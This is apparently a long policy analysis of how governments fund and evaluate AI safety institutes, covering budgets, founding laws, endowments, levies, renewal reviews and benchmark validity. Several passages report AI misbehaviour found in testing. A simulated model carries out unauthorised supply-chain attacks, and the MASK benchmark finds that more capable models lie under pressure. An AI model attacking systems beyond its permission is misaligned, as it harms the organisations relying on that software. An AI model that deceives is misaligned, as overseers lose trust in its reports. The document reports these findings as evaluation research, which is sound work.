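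Congress had still not agreed on an extension by 3 December. *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that a betting market that day put the chance of a shutdown by 12 December at 17.5%. A shutdown would be the third lapse in federal funding in 2026.

A stopgap delays any increase in CAISI's budget and makes the increase harder to spend on permanent staff. At last year's rate, CAISI gets about $2 million for the 72 days to 11 December, or about $5 million if the stopgap runs to the end of March. Such laws also usually forbid agencies to start new activities. Suppose Congress then gives CAISI $20 million for the whole year. CAISI would have $15 million left for six months, an annual rate of $30 million, which would fall back to $20 million in October. A sensible manager would spend the extra on computing or contracts, because it would not last long enough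 to pay for permanent staff.

H.R. 9363, CAISI's founding bill, will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends, so its sponsors may have to start again in January. Obernolte has also worked with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a wider framework that would give CAISI a legal basis and override many state AI laws. Politico reports, according to Lau and colleagues' summary, that Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill the two wrote, and may go ahead without him. CAISI has support in both parties, and its supporters would be wise to keep its founding bill separate from the dispute over state AI laws.

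### Britain's longer settlements

British departments receive multi-year budgets through spending reviews. The 2025 review set capital budgets, which include research, up to 2029/30. DSIT could therefore plan £60 million a year for UK AISI four years ahead. Parliament still votes on the money every year, but a government with a majority can expect to win those votes.

UK AISI can hire someone on a three-year contract with more confidence than CAISI can. However, a spending review is a government's plan, and the next government can change it. In August 2024 a new Labour government shelved two computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource. It said the Conservatives had never set the money aside. But in 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

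No act of Parliament established UK AISI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate to make it a body at arm's length from ministers, but it was still a team inside a department when Andy Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. A minister could close it without repealing a law, though they would have to deal with staff contracts, grant agreements and embarrassing questions in Parliament. The institute is safer than CAISI mainly because recent prime ministers have wanted to keep it.

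The European Union sets research budgets for longer periods than Britain does. Its research programme, Horizon Europe, has a seven-year budget of about €95.5 billion, which protects researchers from yearly negotiations among 27 governments. But in 2024 those governments cut €2.1 billion of it, about 2%, to pay for other priorities. Fixing plans for seven years also makes it harder for a funder to respond to changes. An AI safety programme could guarantee most of its budget for five years and leave perhaps a fifth to allocate each year.

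### What to put in a founding law

Britain's directed research agency, ARIA, has legal protection against closure that UK AISI lacks. The 2022 law that created ARIA prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. That is longer than any parliament, so a new government would have to pass another law to close the agency sooner. The law does not guarantee ARIA's budget. It also exempts the agency from freedom-of-information requests, which saves staff time but makes awards such as those to American companies harder to examine.

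The most useful clauses for a testing institute would cover publication and leadership. A law could require the institute to publish each assessment within, say, 90 days. A minister who wanted to withhold one would have to give written reasons to a committee of legislators with security clearance. The law could also give the director a fixed five-year term and require the government to explain any dismissal. These rules would have addressed CAISI's problems in 2026 more directly than a larger budget would have.

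The drawback of founding an institute by law is that laws are slow to change. A 2022 law listing the tests an institute must run would probably have left out AI agents. The law should therefore define the institute's duties broadly, such as testing the most capable systems, though its rules on publishing can be exact. A new government should also be able to set new priorities, since voters may have chosen it partly to do so. It could tell the institute to study cyberattacks before fraud, but it could not hide what the institute finds.

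### Paying in advance

An endowment is money that an organisation invests and draws on to fund its work. In 2011 Britain's education ministry gave the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests which teaching methods work, £125 million to spend over 15 years. The foundation has outlasted several prime ministers, and in 2022 the ministry gave it another £137 million. Like AI safety research, the foundation's trials can produce findings that ministers don't want, such as evidence that a teaching method they like does not work.

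Endowments are expensive at the start. If an institute can safely spend 4% of its capital each year, UK AISI would need £1.5 billion to pay for £60 million a year indefinitely. If it spent the capital as well, about £770 million would provide £60 million a year for 15 years, assuming returns 2% above inflation. Funding CAISI's present budget indefinitely at the 4% rate would take $250 million, which is 25 years of appropriations at once.

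An endowed institute can publish an unwelcome result without fearing for next year's budget, but it can also ignore good criticism. Its income may also fall well short of its needs if computing becomes more expensive or the field suddenly grows. An endowment makes most sense for a small core of costs, such as the salaries of 20 senior researchers, with ordinary budgets paying for the rest. At £200,000 each, those salaries would require an endowment of £100 million under the 4% rule.

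### Moving the work outside government

An American agency can sponsor a federally funded research and development centre, which a non-profit or university runs under a long-term contract. The centre's staff are not civil servants, so it can pay them more, and a president cannot dismiss them directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes such a centre for the Commerce Department, to advance the science of AI, identify security risks and support CAISI's expertise.

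NIST already sponsors such a centre for cybersecurity, which the non-profit MITRE has run since 2014. NIST could therefore base an AI laboratory's contract on one its lawyers already know. This arrangement would do more to solve the problem of pay than the problem of political control, because the laboratory would still depend on yearly appropriations and the sponsor could refuse to publish the laboratory's reports unless the contract said otherwise. Legislators can also question a government director more easily than a contractor's managers.

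### Charging the developers

A levy makes an industry pay for work on the harm it may cause. British gambling companies have had to pay one since April 2025, and the government expected it to raise about £100 million a year. A fifth goes to research through UKRI, and the rest to prevention and treatment. Before the levy, companies donated voluntarily and chose how much to give and to whom. AI companies that support the Alignment Project still make those choices themselves.

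An AI levy could be small. Four American technology companies plan to invest about $733 billion in 2026, and a 0.014% charge on that would raise a little over $100 million, the amount Obernolte wanted for CAISI. A levy protects the work when general budgets are tight, but not if the industry shrinks suddenly. A few large companies would probably supply most of the money.

A levy on AI companies could lead officials to treat those companies as customers. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and Congress renews the system every five years after negotiations that include the industry. The fees let the agency hire more reviewers and decide faster, but critics say they have also made it too concerned with the companies' wishes. An AI levy would be safer if the law set the rate, the tax authority collected it and the companies had no say in choosing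 projects. Legislators should also require the existing public budget to continue, or the treasury may withdraw its own money.

### Sharing the cost with others

CERN, the European physics laboratory, is funded under a treaty by more than 20 member countries, which pay according to their national income. The treaty makes their contributions more reliable than occasional gifts. The laboratory carried on when Spain left in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983.

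Suppose an institute has five equal funders, and each has a one in ten chance of leaving in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five leave in the same year is one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one leaves is 41%. The institute therefore needs savings because it is quite likely to lose a fifth of its income, even though it is very unlikely to close. The funders' decisions may not be independent, however. A fall in AI companies' share prices could hurt both the companies and the foundations whose wealth depends on them at the same time.

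With more funders, each may also want separate reports or favour its own researchers, and none may feel responsible when the work goes badly. Even with 16 backers, the Alignment Project did not keep its second round on schedule. A treaty or a written five-year commitment would have helped more than another backer.

### Making organisations earn renewal

All these devices can keep an ineffective organisation running. An institute may go on running tests that companies now do better, and its staff will rarely suggest closing it. Its funding is then unavailable to a new team with a better idea. Some governments therefore give public bodies an end date. Texas has done this since 1977. It usually reviews an agency every 12 years and abolishes it unless the legislature votes to keep it. In the United States, contracts for federally funded research centres run for at most five years, and the sponsor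 must review whether a centre is still needed before renewing its contract.

This is a good argument for regular review but a weaker one for automatic closure. In 2015 the legal authority of the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, lapsed for five months even though majorities in both chambers of Congress supported it. The bank's opponents only had to keep the renewal from coming to a vote. An AI safety institute could lapse in the same way during a dispute about something else, such as the war funding now holding up the federal budget.

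A funding end date can also affect the research. Managers who need a minister's approval next spring have a reason to delay an embarrassing report until summer and to prefer projects that will look impressive by then. Junior researchers will start looking for other jobs well before the decision, as staff in American medical laboratories do when a grant is uncertain.

A government can reduce these problems by having outside scientists review the institute every five years and publish their report at least 18 months before the current funding period ends. Funding would then be renewed unless ministers or legislators voted to stop it. If they did, the institute would get one final year of funding to finish experiments, hand over its tests and help staff find other work. The review should not fall in an election year, because a new government might have to decide before it has appointed anyone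 who understands the subject.

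## How can a government tell whether its money has improved safety?

Before a government renews a programme, its reviewers need a way to measure whether the programme has prevented harm. They can easily count papers and prototypes, but not the accidents it prevented. A year without a serious accident is weak evidence that the programme worked, because there might have been none without it.

Reviewers can instead follow the money through the steps that should lead to less harm, and look for a measurable sign at each one.

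| Step | A measurable sign | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Share of approved funds that reaches teams within three months | Bad projects can get paid on time too |
| People | Share of funded researchers still working on AI safety two years later | Some would have stayed without the grant |
| Results | Share of main findings that another team has reproduced | A finding can be correct and useless |
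| Use | Number of developers or regulators that changed a model, test or rule because of a finding | They may have planned the change already |
| Reduced risk | Change in the result of the same test on successive models | Many things besides public money affect it |

Early signs are better for detecting failure than for proving success. For example, if most of the funded researchers have left after a year, there is little point in assessing whether their work reduced risk.

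UK AISI's own tests show how hard the last step is to interpret. Its timed attacks on safeguards had shown a large improvement between two models. But in September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other organisations rely on, more often than the company's earlier models. Neither result shows what the institute's budget achieved, because developers build safeguards for their own reasons and Astra might have been worse without outside testing.

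### Counting papers called "safety"

*Still a drop in the bucket*, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, gives the broadest count of AI safety papers. It estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research.

To identify safety research, ETO had staff label articles by hand, wrote rules to estimate the label from keywords and other clues, and trained a classifier on those estimates. Its definition covers research on making AI systems do their job in the real world with few harmful side effects, including work on bias, explainability and robustness, but leaves out most work on privacy. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* points out that the definition involves judgement calls and that not all safety research appears in public papers.

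*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a narrower definition but covers only three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified 4.2% of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers checked for 2026 were linked to the safety organisations or funders on the project's list, so most of the growth came from other researchers.

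If a count based on titles and abstracts shows a rise in safety papers, many researchers may have taken up safety, or many may now describe their usual work differently. The count can't distinguish between these explanations, because titles and abstracts are the easiest parts of a paper to reword. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists the wish to appeal to grantmakers among the causes of such relabelling. To check for it, a funder could give outside reviewers the methods and results of a team's papers from before and after the grant, without the introductions, and ask whether the research had changed.

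Relabelling can also hide safety work. *A genealogy of AI safety* notes that the word "safety" has been disappearing from the names of organisations in the field, including the British and American institutes. If researchers drop the word too, a keyword count could fall while the research continues.

Comparisons between countries can also mislead. ETO's *AI safety* page shows that India's yearly output of articles grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States, but that Indian articles averaged 13 citations and American ones 48. It would be unfair for a minister to present the growth as a triumph, or for an opponent to present the citations as a failure, because India started from a small base and many of its papers are too new to have gathered citations.

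### When a safety score measures something else

Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score that captured about 71% of the differences between 26 chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

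| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
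| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by that standard ETHICS and TruthfulQA were capability tests too. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. A company could raise its score on those benchmarks by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

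The choice of formula can cause the problem by itself. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and always reports 90% confidence, while another answers 60% correctly and always reports 60% confidence. In both cases, the reported confidence matches the accuracy exactly. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also rewards accuracy, so the first model scores 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) and the second 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4). Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy. The correlation fell to 20.1% when they used a formula that measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

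These results describe models from 2024 or earlier, and later studies have found different relationships between capability and safety. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models lie under pressure. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (about 10%) between a model's capability and its tendency to take dangerous actions.

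*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that more capable models were generally safer, but it excluded runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored 15 models on human-rights scenarios. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of metric and models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Scores had a 71% correlation with general knowledge when they counted both missed dangers and false alarms, but only 16% when they counted false alarms alone. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 on R-Judge's main score, higher than five of the 21 models. Wang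 and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

Even a good benchmark score can be a poor measure of actual harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks. Most also ignored how often people make each kind of dangerous request. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused similar shares of requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful or toxic requests (95.1%). But hateful or toxic requests are nearly three times as common, so the model would answer about 69 of them per million requests of all kinds, compared with 11 about self-harm.

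A funder that pays for a new safety method should ask for results on the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to abandon such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular, but a grant agreement can require the comparison.

### Safety research that improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also made AI more capable. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second predicts people will prefer. This can teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but it makes the chatbot much more useful too. Companies adopted RLHF widely, and *A genealogy of AI safety* describes it as having "dissolved into mainstream ML" (machine learning).

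*The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on improving RLHF, describes two possible effects of its research. Better feedback could help AI with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, such as alignment research. It could also make AI systems more capable in general and bring forward the dangers of very advanced AI.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls capability gains from safety research "capabilities externalities" and recommends that safety researchers avoid them, because their work should make AI safer than it would have become by default. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automating research with AI may speed up capability more than safety, because safety is harder to measure, and that safeguards could fall behind.

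Supporters of alignment research, however, argue that how well people can direct a system is different from what it can do, and needs work even if it improves as systems become more capable. There is also the practical argument that a safety method protects people only if companies adopt it, and that they are more likely to adopt one that improves their products than one that makes them worse.

A public funder can settle most cases by asking whether the work would have happened without its money (additionality). Companies will pay for methods that help sell chatbots, so a government would do more by funding research into whether a popular method such as RLHF fails in dangerous situations.

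### What would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe what a funded team would have done without its grant. A survey of recipients, like the one Fast Grants ran, can't replace a comparison with similar people who didn't get the money.

One method is to compare applicants just above and just below the funding line. If a panel funds every proposal that scores at least 80, the teams that scored 79 and 81 were probably about equally good, so a later difference between them is mostly due to the money. Economists have used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study Dutch research grants awarded according to a jury's scores.

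In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015) studied New Zealand's Marsden Fund, accounting for researchers' earlier output and the panel's ranking of their proposals. Funded teams published 6–15% more papers than they would have without the grant. At an effect of 10%, a team that published 11 papers would have published ten without it. The panel's evaluations did not reliably predict which researchers would do well later.

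Regression discontinuity fails if the funder doesn't follow the reviewers' scores. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of an NIH training programme, found that the method doesn't fit many funding schemes because staff can choose a lower-ranked applicant. In that programme, the reviewers' recommendations predicted later success better than the staff's choices, so the Marsden Fund's experience may not be typical.

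Awarding funding by lottery gives a cleaner comparison, because only chance separates the winners from the losers. The Dutch government did this with vouchers that small companies could spend on research at public institutes. *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?* (2006), by the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), found that of every ten vouchers, eight paid for projects that would not otherwise have happened, one paid for a project that would have gone ahead anyway, and one went unused.

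That is very high additionality, but a follow-up study, CPB (2007), found only some evidence that the vouchers improved companies' production processes, and none that they led to new or better products. The companies also didn't work with public institutes more often over the next year and a half. A programme can therefore cause a lot of extra research without much lasting change.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small research grants partly by lottery since 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports a wider mix of applicants and winners and says the trial has been extended to 2028. The Academy has promised a full analysis of the effect on research once the trial ends.

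### What 60 winners and 41 losers could reveal

UK AISI's Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 finalists, which leaves 41 unfunded people or teams to compare them with. Suppose that after two years 45 of the 60 funded finalists (75%) and 20 of the 41 unfunded ones (49%) are working on alignment. The difference would be 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 45 points.

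If the grants caused the whole difference, they kept about 16 teams in the field that would otherwise have left. Dividing the project's £27 million by 16 gives £1.7 million per extra team, nearly four times the average grant. The confidence interval runs from about £1 million to £6 million. This is a harsh measure of the scheme because it leaves out any benefit to the other teams, such as working faster or on a larger scale.

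The winners were also probably better to begin with, since UK AISI selected them for their quality. Comparing only the ten finalists just above the funding cutoff with the ten just below it would reduce this bias, but the margin of error could then be as large as 44 points either way. UK AISI could instead have funded the best 40 proposals outright and awarded the other 20 grants by lottery among the next 40. One round would still leave a margin of about 31 points, but five rounds would cut it to about 14, so regular grant rounds are useful for evaluation as well as for researchers.

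Comparing funded and unfunded finalists would not show whether the scheme attracted newcomers to the field, because both groups had already applied. It could also miss the most important results. If one project in 100 leads to a breakthrough, a group of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none (0.99⁶⁰), even if the funder chose well. If a funded project publishes a method that the unfunded finalists then use, the grant's success will make the two groups look more alike.

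The comparison would at least be cheap. Paying all 101 finalists £200 each for an interview would cost £20,200, less than 0.1% of the grants. Outside scientists could also assess both groups' research without knowing who had received money. The main difficulty is finding the unsuccessful finalists two years later and persuading them to take part, so a funder should ask all applicants for consent when they apply.

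### Evaluations so far

No independent evaluation of UK AISI appears to be public. *Our 2025 year in review* describes the institute's achievements, but its own director wrote it. The first evaluation strategy from DSIT (2025), the ministry that then ran the institute, calls for strong evidence on what works and for whom. The Cabinet Office would now have to arrange an independent evaluation of the institute.

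The Cabinet Office's critical review of Japan's institute comes closer to an evaluation. It identified a failure early in the chain, though it had no comparison group and didn't measure risk.
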